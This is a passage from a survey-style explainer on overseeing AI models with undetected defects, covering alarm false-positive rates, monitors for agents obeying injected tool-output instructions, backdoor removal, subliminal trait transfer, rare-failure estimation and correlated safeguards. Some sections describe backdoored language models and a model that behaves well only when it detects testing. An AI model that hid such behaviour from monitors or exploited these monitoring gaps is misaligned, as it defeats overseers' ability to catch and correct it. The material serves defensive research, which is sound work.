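Even a good detector's alarms will mostly be false if failures are rare. Suppose one output in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of the bad outputs but also flags 1% of the good ones. The table shows the results for a million outputs.

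| | Bad output | Good output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are right, but checking the same number of outputs at random would turn up about one failure. The detector is therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but it is wrong too often to block outputs automatically. Naagarajan and Streif reached the same conclusion from their agents. At a threshold that flags 10% of good runs, 25% of their detector's alarms would be right if 5% of runs fail, and 6% would be right if 1% fail. They recommend using its scores to rank runs for human review.

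A monitor can have a high AUC and still have no usable threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that predict whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. This can happen because AUC averages over all thresholds. If every bad output scores higher than exactly 92% of good ones, the AUC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of good outputs catches none of the bad ones.

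Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent checks of a harmless task (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of trusted data. One method sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent normal cases. The chance that more than 5% of new normal cases will exceed it is at most 0.95ᵐ, so Gao calculates that 95% confidence requires 59 cases. By the same formula, limiting false alarms to one in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 cases.

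The threshold can also go out of date. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that routine updates to a language model changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, even though the AUC barely moved. An overseer who watched only the AUC would have missed most of these changes. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

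### Acting on an alarm without a reason

If a person can check the flagged output directly, an alarm doesn't need to come with an explanation. A radiologist who rechecks a flagged X-ray may see the pneumonia that the model missed. With 111 false alarms for every real one, the main obstacle is the reviewer's limited time and attention.

The diamond case is harder because the output looks right. The reviewer sees a prediction that the cameras will show a diamond, agrees with it, and may dismiss the alert as another false alarm. Because rereading the output doesn't help, the overseer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answer, such as what someone finds by visiting the vault.

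An overseer can sometimes recover the right answer from the model's activations. Mallen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to do this using only Alice's easy questions, then applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best classifier recovered 75% of the gap in AUC between following Bob's rule and answering as well as the model could for Alice. After an alarm, an overseer might use a classifier's predictions to decide which answers to check first, but would still need to check them.

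*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) points out that detecting an agent's failure is worthwhile only if something acts on the detection. An operator can pause the agent before it makes a payment, undo its last step, or give the task to someone else without knowing what went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif warn that an operator could also use a lightweight detector to quietly drop failing runs, and they recommend recording every alarm.

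A record of alarms can also help people find an explanation later. If fifty alarms fall into one group, researchers can look for what those inputs share, alter them one property at a time, and see when the alarm stops. If the search fails, they can still use the flagged inputs as training examples, provided someone can supply the right answers. ARC suggests shutting the system down after an alarm and retraining it on the input that triggered it. It acknowledges that this may not be enough when nobody can judge the right answer for that input, or when a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

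## Can a defect be trained away without being found?

Retraining a model after an alarm requires at least one input that set the alarm off. Some methods instead try to remove a defect before anyone has seen it cause a failure. They make the model depend less on a whole category of cues, such as those that a tiny change to an image can reverse, without anyone having to know which cues the category contains.

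### Training against the worst case

The best-studied method is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed as one problem inside another:

minimum over θ of E[maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label and S for the set of allowed perturbations δ. L is the loss, which is large when the network gives the right label a low probability, and E is the average over the data. The inner problem is to find the most damaging perturbation for each image, and the outer one is to find weights that keep even that damage small. In practice, training alternates between them:

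1. Add a small random perturbation to a training image.
2. Shift each colour value slightly in the direction that increases the loss. Cut back any value that has moved further than the limit.
3. Repeat the second step, typically ten times.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image, keeping its correct label.
5. Compute new perturbations for the next images, because the old ones may not work on the new weights.

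The search can miss the worst perturbation, so a low loss doesn't prove safety the way a certificate would. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the same image, the perturbations it found were all about equally damaging.

The invented task with 10,000 weak numbers and one sturdy number shows why this removes cues that nobody has identified. Each weak number averages 0.02 times the label. If the adversary can shift it by up to 0.04, its worst-case average is -0.02 times the label, so giving it any weight makes the worst case worse. The best weighted sum therefore uses only the sturdy number. If the limit is 0.01 instead, each weak number still averages 0.01 times the label in the worst case, and the best weighted sum uses them all. The table shows the accuracy of the best weighted sum for each limit.

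| Limit in training | No shift | Shift of 0.01 | Shift of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 90.9% | 8.7% |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 92.0% | 22.8% |
| 0.04 | 84.1% | 83.9% | 83.1% |

Whoever sets the limit decides which cues training removes, without needing to know what they are. Too low a limit leaves the fragile cue almost untouched. A high limit lowers ordinary accuracy by 14.6 points here, because the weak numbers carried real information.

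### How robust are the best classifiers?

The standard test uses CIFAR-10 and lets a fixed set of four attacks change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). A modified version of that network scored 75.28% against the four attacks and 73.10% against a stronger one. The best result, which is not on the leaderboard, comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues). They used a different network design and trained it much longer, mostly on computer-generated pictures.

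| Network | Ordinary images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

In the table, robust networks lose little accuracy on unaltered images, or even gain some, but the ordinary network in the first row is not a strong one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's robust networks with better baselines. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. With 100 classes instead of ten, that gap grew to 17.5 points. The ten most robust networks on CIFAR-10 averaged 93.65%, against 99.50% for the best ordinary classifier of any design, so they made nearly 13 times as many mistakes.

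More computing power alone probably won't close the remaining gap in robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on generated data of varying amount and quality, and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts that robust accuracy rises slowly and levels off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. The later result from Wu and colleagues is consistent with a slow rise, since five times as much training raised their network's score from 72.17% to 74.97%.

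### Do people recognise the cues that remain?

If adversarial training removes the cues that people cannot see, a robust network should respond to changes that people recognise. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) tested this by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the image in the direction that most increased the network's probability for a class, until that probability exceeded 90%.

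With an ordinary network, the finished "cat" still looked like noise. With a network that scored 43% on the robustness test, the images for every class looked like noise too. With one that scored 60%, the dog and the horse were recognisable, and with one that scored 71%, so was the deer. A person still couldn't recognise the images for the other seven classes.

The researchers also measured how varied the images were that a network accepted as one class. They found the variance λ of the images along each independent direction and computed

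(sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²).

If images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the rest, this gives 9/3 = 3, so the score is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. Real photographs of a CIFAR-10 class score about 10. Images that an ordinary network accepts score about 3,060 out of 3,072, so almost any kind of variation is allowed. The most robust networks score about 250 on average, and the three recognisable classes scored between 80 and 140. Across 18 networks, greater robustness went with lower scores. This is a correlation, since nobody had trained the networks to lower the score, but it suggests that robust networks have lost many of the cues that people don't share and still have many left.

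Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether people can still recognise the images that a robust network gets wrong. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 perturbed test images. Three members of the research team labelled these images and were right about 64% of the time. If they had labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

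The team judged 727 of the images invalid because too few labellers could identify the original object. In 39% of these, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. The perturbation had in effect changed the picture into one of a different animal or vehicle, and the network was responding to something people could also see. Some of the remaining "failures" are therefore faults in the test, which is valid only if a change of 8 steps never alters what a picture shows.

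That leaves 1,902 images, nearly a fifth of the test, that people could still classify correctly and the network could not. Some of these involve no fragile cue, because the network gets 632 test images wrong without any perturbation. The split between valid and invalid images is approximate, because only three people labelled them, all from the team that built the network. But the split would have to be badly wrong for the robust network to be relying only on cues that people share.

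### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

Adversarial training is much less reliable against failures unlike the ones it trains on. KataGo's developers trained it against the ring strategy, and new attackers beat it with variations on the ring. Backdoors are even harder to train away, because a search through small perturbations is unlikely to produce a trigger that is an object such as a fork.

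Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, therefore perturbed activations. If f is the first part of the network and g the rest, ordinary adversarial training makes g(f(x + δ)) as wrong as possible before adjusting the weights, while the latent version does the same to

g(f(x) + δ).

Suppose the first part of a network turns a picture of a fork into an activation with a large "fork" component, and a backdoor in the second part responds to that component. A perturbation can then add the component directly, without anyone finding a picture of a fork or knowing that forks matter. Training the network to give the correct label for the perturbed activation weakens the backdoor. The search for perturbations can also reach activations that no real input would produce, so some of the training may be wasted on failures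 that could never happen.

To test this, the researchers planted eight backdoors in an image classifier. They then trained it on images without triggers while perturbing its activations. They measured its accuracy on ordinary images, on images with the triggers, and under 18 kinds of attack that the training had not used. For each method, they drew a curve of the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Latent training increased the area under this curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the new attacks and for backdoors triggered by a patch. For backdoors triggered by an object in the scene, such as the fork in the example, the advantage was only 1.5%. Ordinary adversarial training often made the classifier more vulnerable to the new attacks than it had been before.

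The results were less consistent for Llama 2 7B, a language model with eight backdoors, each of which made it produce nonsense in response to a keyword. Latent training removed the backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training when the clean data came from one collection of conversations, and worse when it came from another. In some runs, further training strengthened the backdoors, whichever kind of perturbation the researchers used. An overseer who didn't know the keywords could not have told which runs weakened the backdoors and which strengthened them.

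Latent training also reduces ordinary performance, though it usually gave more robustness for the same loss. In one experiment, researchers wanted a model to forget how to write undesirable replies. Under every method, its performance on desirable and undesirable replies moved together, so it couldn't lose one ability without losing some of the other. The researchers also found that latent training was sensitive to which layer they perturbed, and they had no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later variant that directs the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours. This variant requires someone to name the behaviour, but still not the cue that triggers it.

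### Pruning what verified examples do not use

A developer can weaken every part of a model that has played no role in behaviour people have checked, instead of trying to provoke unknown failures. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) considers a user who receives a finished model and has a few hundred examples on which its answers and explanations look right. The model may still rely on a spurious signal that is missing from those examples, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioner's body language.

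In its simplest form, their method multiplies the activation a of each neuron by

c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ),

where E[a²] is the average of the squared activation over the verified examples and λ sets the strength of the pruning. Take λ = 1 and a model that recognises horses partly by a photographer's copyright tag. A neuron that detects the animal might have an average squared activation of 9 on the verified pictures, so it keeps 9/10 of its strength. The neuron for the tag might average 0.01 because none of those pictures has a tag, so it keeps about 1%. When tagged pictures of cats turn up later, the model no longer calls them horses.

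One neuron may respond to both horses and tags, and the rule cannot separate the two. A second version therefore applies the same formula to combinations of neurons that vary together on the verified examples.

Linhardt and colleagues tested both versions with 700 verified images per class. In one test, 70% of the handwritten 8s in the training data had a small mark in the corner. Adding the mark to every test digit lowered the original model's accuracy by about 30%. After pruning, the mark made almost no difference, and accuracy on clean digits stayed within 4% of the original.

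A more realistic test used photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain coloured patches. The second version raised accuracy on images with patches by more than 10 percentage points, without lowering it on clean ones. Ordinary retraining on the same patch-free images improved accuracy on clean images but left the reliance on patches almost unchanged. Keeping a cue out of the new training data is evidently not enough to stop a model from relying on it. But pruning doesn't always help. For a classifier that associated grey frames with mountain bikes, no method improved results on framed pictures.

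The user can't measure how much of the unknown cue is left, so there is no direct way to choose λ. The researchers set it as high as they could without losing more than 5% of accuracy on the verified data. When they allowed larger losses, accuracy eventually fell on images both with and without the spurious cue, because the pruning had begun removing features the model needed. The model also often lost accuracy on clean images when the verified set had only 25 images per class, too few to show everything it has to recognise.

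This suggests that rare abilities are most at risk. If a real but unusual sign of skin cancer appears in none of the verified photographs, the rule removes the model's sensitivity to it, just as it removes sensitivity to coloured patches. The user would probably not notice, because the accuracy they can measure would not change.

### Repairing a backdoor that no test can find

Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor so well that no practical test distinguishes the model from one without a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can still be possible to remove such a backdoor without detecting it, by applying the same repair to every model, whether or not it has one.

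The repair draws on an idea from complexity theory called random self-reducibility: for some problems, one can work out the answer to a particular question from the answers to random ones. Suppose the right answer to any number x from 0 to 112 is 5x, with the count returning to 0 after 112. A model gives the right answer everywhere except at 40, where an attacker has made it say 3. The user wants the answer for 40 and doesn't trust the model there. They pick a random number r, ask the model about 40 + r and about r, and subtract the second answer from the first:

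5(40 + r) − 5r = 200, which becomes 200 − 113 = 87.

This is the right answer, and the user can get it without knowing the 5. Each question on its own is a random number, so the attacker's trigger comes up only by chance. Only 2 of the 113 possible values of r make either question 40, so the result is wrong at most 1.8% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent attempts reduces the risk to below 0.1%.

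In this example, the repaired answer is guaranteed to be right with high probability for every input, including the trigger, if two assumptions hold. The true answers must follow a rule of a known form, here multiplication by some fixed number, and the model must be right on most random inputs. The defender needs no access to the weights and assumes nothing about how the attacker built the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise base their proofs on properties of the true labels rather than of the model, and their methods only need to query the model.

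The first assumption is the harder one to meet, because nobody knows a rule that gives the label of one photograph from the labels of randomly chosen others. The theory therefore doesn't yet offer a repair for ordinary image classifiers or chatbots. The second assumption excludes any defect that affects a large share of inputs. The repair can also remove a real exception to the rule. If 40 were one, the calculation would replace the correct answer with 87.

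### Choosing where training data comes from

Subliminal learning requires a different precaution, because the defect enters through another model's outputs and filtering their content doesn't stop it. A developer could instead restrict which models may produce training data for which others. The obvious rule is that a model should not train on outputs from another model with the same starting weights unless people have checked the model producing the outputs for unwanted traits.

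Such a rule would block the strongest route, since Tang and colleagues found that transfer without shared starting weights was much rarer and usually weak. But it would also require developers to replace a lot of convenient data. Vo and colleagues list ways in which developers already build chains of related models, such as refining a model on its own outputs or training an open model on text from its own chat version.

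The rule would have to cover every model in the chain, because a developer who checked only the model that directly produced the data could miss where a trait came from. In the chains of ten students that Vo and colleagues studied, the owl preference weakened by only about a tenth per generation after the first student. They had chosen two of the three chains because the teachers produced plenty of usable data, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

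A different starting point does not guarantee that a model will avoid picking up another model's trait, either. Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues, who found that ordinary prose, unlike most number lists, can carry a trait between models of different designs. Most training data is prose, so a rule based on the number experiments may be too lenient.

Keeping records is also hard, because text on the web increasingly comes from models and is seldom labeled with the model that wrote it. Watermarks could help. To add one, a developer slightly alters the probabilities with which a model chooses its words, which leaves a statistical trace in everything the model writes. According to Vo and colleagues, a purpose-built test can find this trace even in a second model trained on the text. An overseer could then tell that a model had learned from a source the rule forbids, but only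 if the owner of that source had watermarked it.

### A cue that every choice misses

Each of these methods requires somebody to choose the perturbations, the verified examples, the form of the true rule or the permitted sources, and the model keeps relying on any cue that the choice doesn't cover. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on a faint speckle and on a hospital's tag. Adversarial training with small perturbations would weaken its reliance on the speckle but not on the tag, which is too conspicuous for a change of 8 steps to remove. Pruning with X-rays from a hospital that uses no tags would weaken its reliance on the tag but not on the speckle, which appears on those X-rays too.

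A developer could use both methods on this classifier and still miss some cues. A laboratory's staining method, for example, can change a slide by much more than 8 steps, and every verified slide is stained. Adding slides from more laboratories would make pruning keep more of the activity related to stains. Latent training might reach the cue if the developer happened to pick a suitable layer and a large enough perturbation. Randomly recolouring the training slides would be more reliable. Researchers similarly reduced image networks' reliance on texture by repainting photographs in different styles, but they did this because they already knew that texture was the problem.

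## Can the harm be bounded if the defect stays unknown?

A model may still rely on an unknown cue after adversarial training and pruning. Even so, an overseer may be able to limit how often the model fails, or how much damage a failure can do.

### What a clean test shows

The simplest way to bound the failure rate is to test the model on inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use. If it fails on a fraction p of such inputs, the chance that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 tests, that chance is 5% when p is 0.03%. An overseer who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. For n tests, the limit is roughly 3/n.

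This limit covers all defects combined, including those that depend on cues nobody can perceive. But a rate of 0.03% still allows 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in 100 million uses would take about 300 million tests without a failure. Testing also counts only the failures that somebody recognises, so in the stolen diamond example a tester would mark the model's prediction as a success.

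The limit no longer holds when the system is used on a different mix of inputs from the one it was tested on. Suppose a pneumonia classifier fails on every X-ray with a certain hospital tag, and one X-ray in 50,000 has that tag where the overseer tests it. A sample of 10,000 X-rays would then have an 82% chance of including no tagged ones. With no failures in the sample, the overseer would correctly conclude that the failure rate there is below 0.03% (the true rate is 0.002%). But at a hospital that tags half its X-rays, the same classifier would fail half the time.

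A weaker limit still holds if no input is more than k times as common in use as in testing, because the failure rate can then be at most k times as high. In this example k is 25,000, and 25,000 times 0.03% is 750%, which rules nothing out because a failure rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) suggest testing on a mix of inputs wide enough that every input the model could meet in use has at least a small chance of appearing. They are concerned with a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only if it is. With such a mix, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate on the mix, where k is finite but may be enormous. If k is a million, guaranteeing a failure rate below one in a million in use requires a rate below one in 10¹² on the mix, which is far too low to measure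 by random testing.

### Certificates for small changes

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer can't change within a stated range of inputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the range for a method that can turn any image classifier into one with certificates:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value in each. The noise follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ.
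2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Answer with the class that comes up most often.

Let p₁ be the probability of the top class on a noisy copy and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. If σ is 0.5, the top class has 90% and the runner-up 10%, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1.

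The proof works because a perturbation moves the cloud of noisy copies, and if the move is short, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues considered all the classifiers that give the top class 90% on the old cloud and asked which would give it the least on the new one. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the top class's share to 61% at worst. At length 0.64 the share can fall to 50%, and the answer might change.

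Nobody can calculate p₁ and p₂ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling, and the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class, the lower bound on p₁ at 95% confidence is only 99.7%, which gives a radius of 1.37 at this noise level.

The noise also makes images harder to recognise. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results on ImageNet, where random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. An image counts towards certified accuracy if the classifier labels it correctly and its radius is at least the one shown.

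| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

Later researchers certified larger radii by adding adversarial training, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

Smoothing works with networks of any size because it only needs their answers. Exact verification analyses the network's calculation to determine whether any perturbation within the range changes the answer. In 2019 it could handle networks with up to about 100,000 activations, but networks that large had to be trained in a way that restricted what they could learn. Work on verification continues, and eight teams entered the 2025 round of an annual contest for verification tools, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks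 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

A certificate protects against fragile cues without anyone having to identify them, but only within its radius. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 0.64 spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than half a step out of 255. Changing every value by 8 steps, as the standard robustness test for CIFAR-10 allows, would give a length of about 12. Using a new hospital's scanner could easily change an X-ray by more than that.

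The new X-ray can have its own certificate, but this guarantees only that small changes to the image won't change the answer, which may still be wrong. If a classifier answers "pneumonia" because of a conspicuous tag, small changes won't hide the tag, so the wrong answer may come with a large radius. Text has no obvious equivalent of a radius, because the number of words changed doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, and translation preserves the meaning even though it changes every word. Researchers have extended smoothing to ranges of other shapes, but somebody has to specify the shape, and nobody knows how to specify one for "any hospital" or "any topic".

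### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton, both then at ARC, looked for ways to estimate failure rates that random testing can't measure. Their methods require precise definitions of the failure and the inputs, but not of the cue. They used small language models of one, two and four layers, and defined failure as the model's top choice for the next token being one particular token. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish.

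To find the true rates, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then chose 256 tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had to estimate these rates using no more computing power than 65,536 runs of the model.

One approach, importance sampling, estimates a failure rate by making the failure more common in testing and then correcting for the increase. Suppose a model fails when two rare words both appear in the input, and each appears independently in one input in 1,000, so the true failure rate is one in a million. If a program generates test inputs that each include each word half the time, independently, a quarter of them cause failures. Each word is now 500 times as common as usual, so the pair is 250,000 times as common, and dividing a quarter by 250,000 gives the true rate.

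This works only if the program can find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton's alternative collects activations from ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. The method doesn't need to find an input that causes the failure, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

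Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by recombining activations, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't search for failures, because some failures are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function as random immediately gives a good estimate of how often that output occurs.

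In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest outputs as zero, while recombining activations tends to overestimate it. Their method reaches the rare output in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the output, varies them slightly, and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass at each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million.

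When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer one. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better. An overseer guarding against a catastrophe would probably prefer the method that errs on the high side.

None of these estimates is a guaranteed limit. In both studies the "failure" was a single token, but harmful behaviour usually involves long answers or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton note that one could define a failure as another model answering "yes" when asked whether some code has bugs, but that model's mistakes would then affect the estimate.

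### Explanations that only a computer needs to read

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) wider programme aims to have an algorithm, rather than a person, use an explanation of a model's structure to estimate the model's failure rate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states that the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the program can multiply their rates to get a catastrophe rate of one in 10¹⁸. Measuring the three rates separately takes roughly 3 million samples, whereas measuring the catastrophe rate directly would take about 10¹⁸.

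ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such a program can always match or beat sampling in the same computing time, given a suitable explanation about as long as the list of the network's weights. ARC expects it to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. The program must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it means that the program's estimates must not rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

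Suppose a network has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a rough calculation from its weights suggests an average output of 0, but 100 tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic program would estimate it as 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, unless it had an explanation that covered the other inputs. This caution could matter for a model that behaves well only during tests. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer argues that training has shaped a model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

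The most developed result is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They start with inputs that follow a bell curve and work out how each layer changes the distribution. For example, a neuron might add 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, where the inputs are independent and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The sum also has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the neuron then replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 0.40. Its output no longer follows a bell curve, so the method tracks further statistics that describe the difference.

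In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method had about 1/1,000 of sampling's squared error with two hidden layers and 1/10 to 1/100 with four, for the same amount of computation. With eight layers, tracking the most detailed statistics made the method less accurate than sampling. The method did especially well on rare outputs. With the computation needed for about 5,700 samples, its error was below 30% even for events 100 times too rare for that many samples to measure.

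Depth remains a problem. In 2026 ARC held a public contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks. In the opening phase, the networks had 32 layers and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then switched to wider networks with 16 layers to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

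Trained networks, the ones that matter for safety, are harder because training gives the weights a structure that the method must account for. Winer wants to record this structure as it forms. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can practically learn anything from the code except what the program does. If training could produce a network like that, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. Winer concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using structure to improve an estimate.

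One objection is that an explanation of why a model does well in training may leave out anything that doesn't affect its performance there. A critic commenting on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* sees no way to make explanations reliably cover a hidden plan without also spending effort on countless irrelevant details. In a 2026 reply, someone who had returned to ARC says the group now has much clearer answers to most such questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

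In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a network's behaviour has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. Nobody can yet predict, without running GPT-5.6, how often it will solve random mathematics problems. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

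### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

ARC's estimates can be wrong because assumptions such as independence may fail. A proof would remove that doubt. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small one-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a list.

Running a network on every possible input always proves its accuracy, but for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. Someone who understands the network can write a shorter proof. If its answer depended only on comparisons between two numbers at a time, for instance, checking the 64² = 4,096 possible pairs might be enough. A shorter proof therefore shows more understanding of the network's structure, provided it still gives a useful limit on how badly the network can perform. *Evaluating Explanations*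 (2025) describes how a program turns an explanation of the network into such a limit. A more faithful explanation allows a tighter limit, while a false one can make the limit useless but can't make it wrong.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding does shorten proofs. Their main obstacle was the many small errors that arise when an explanation describes a network only approximately. A worst-case proof has to cover the case where these errors all push in the same direction. If there are 1,000 errors of up to 0.01 each, the proof must allow for a total of 10, although errors with random signs would typically add up to about 0.3. The researchers suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case, which would bring their approach closer to ARC's.

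A proof that a model is 99% accurate would limit the total errors from all its defects, including any that nobody can describe. But the limit would hold only for the inputs the proof covers, just as a clean test result holds only for the population the test samples.

### Backups that fail together

An overseer can also add a second system and let an action go ahead only if both approve it. If each wrongly approves 1% of actions and their failures are independent, both will do so 0.01% of the time. With a correlation of r between failures, the rate is

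0.01² + r × 0.01 × 0.99.

| Correlation between failures | Both fail | Failures per million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.21% | 2,080 |
| 0.77 | 0.77% | 7,723 |
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |

Even a weak correlation between models' errors removes most of the benefit of adding a second model as a safeguard, and language models' errors are strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting errors aren't the same as wrongly approving an action, so 0.77 is only a rough guide to how well the safeguard would work.

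Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong on a multiple-choice test picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared some confident mistakes on science questions, though it compared them on only 46.

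Buying models from different companies may not limit the harm much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and a Writer model that have no publicly stated connection but gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. It also reports that more accurate models tend to share more errors, so the two best models could have similar weaknesses.

None of these studies measured cues that people can't perceive. But perturbations often transfer between image classifiers trained on similar photographs, which suggests that classifiers can share those cues too. A better backup would use different evidence. A laboratory test for pneumonia does not depend on an X-ray's tag or speckle, and a drug pump's fixed maximum dose applies no matter why a model recommended too much.

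### Limits on what a failure can do

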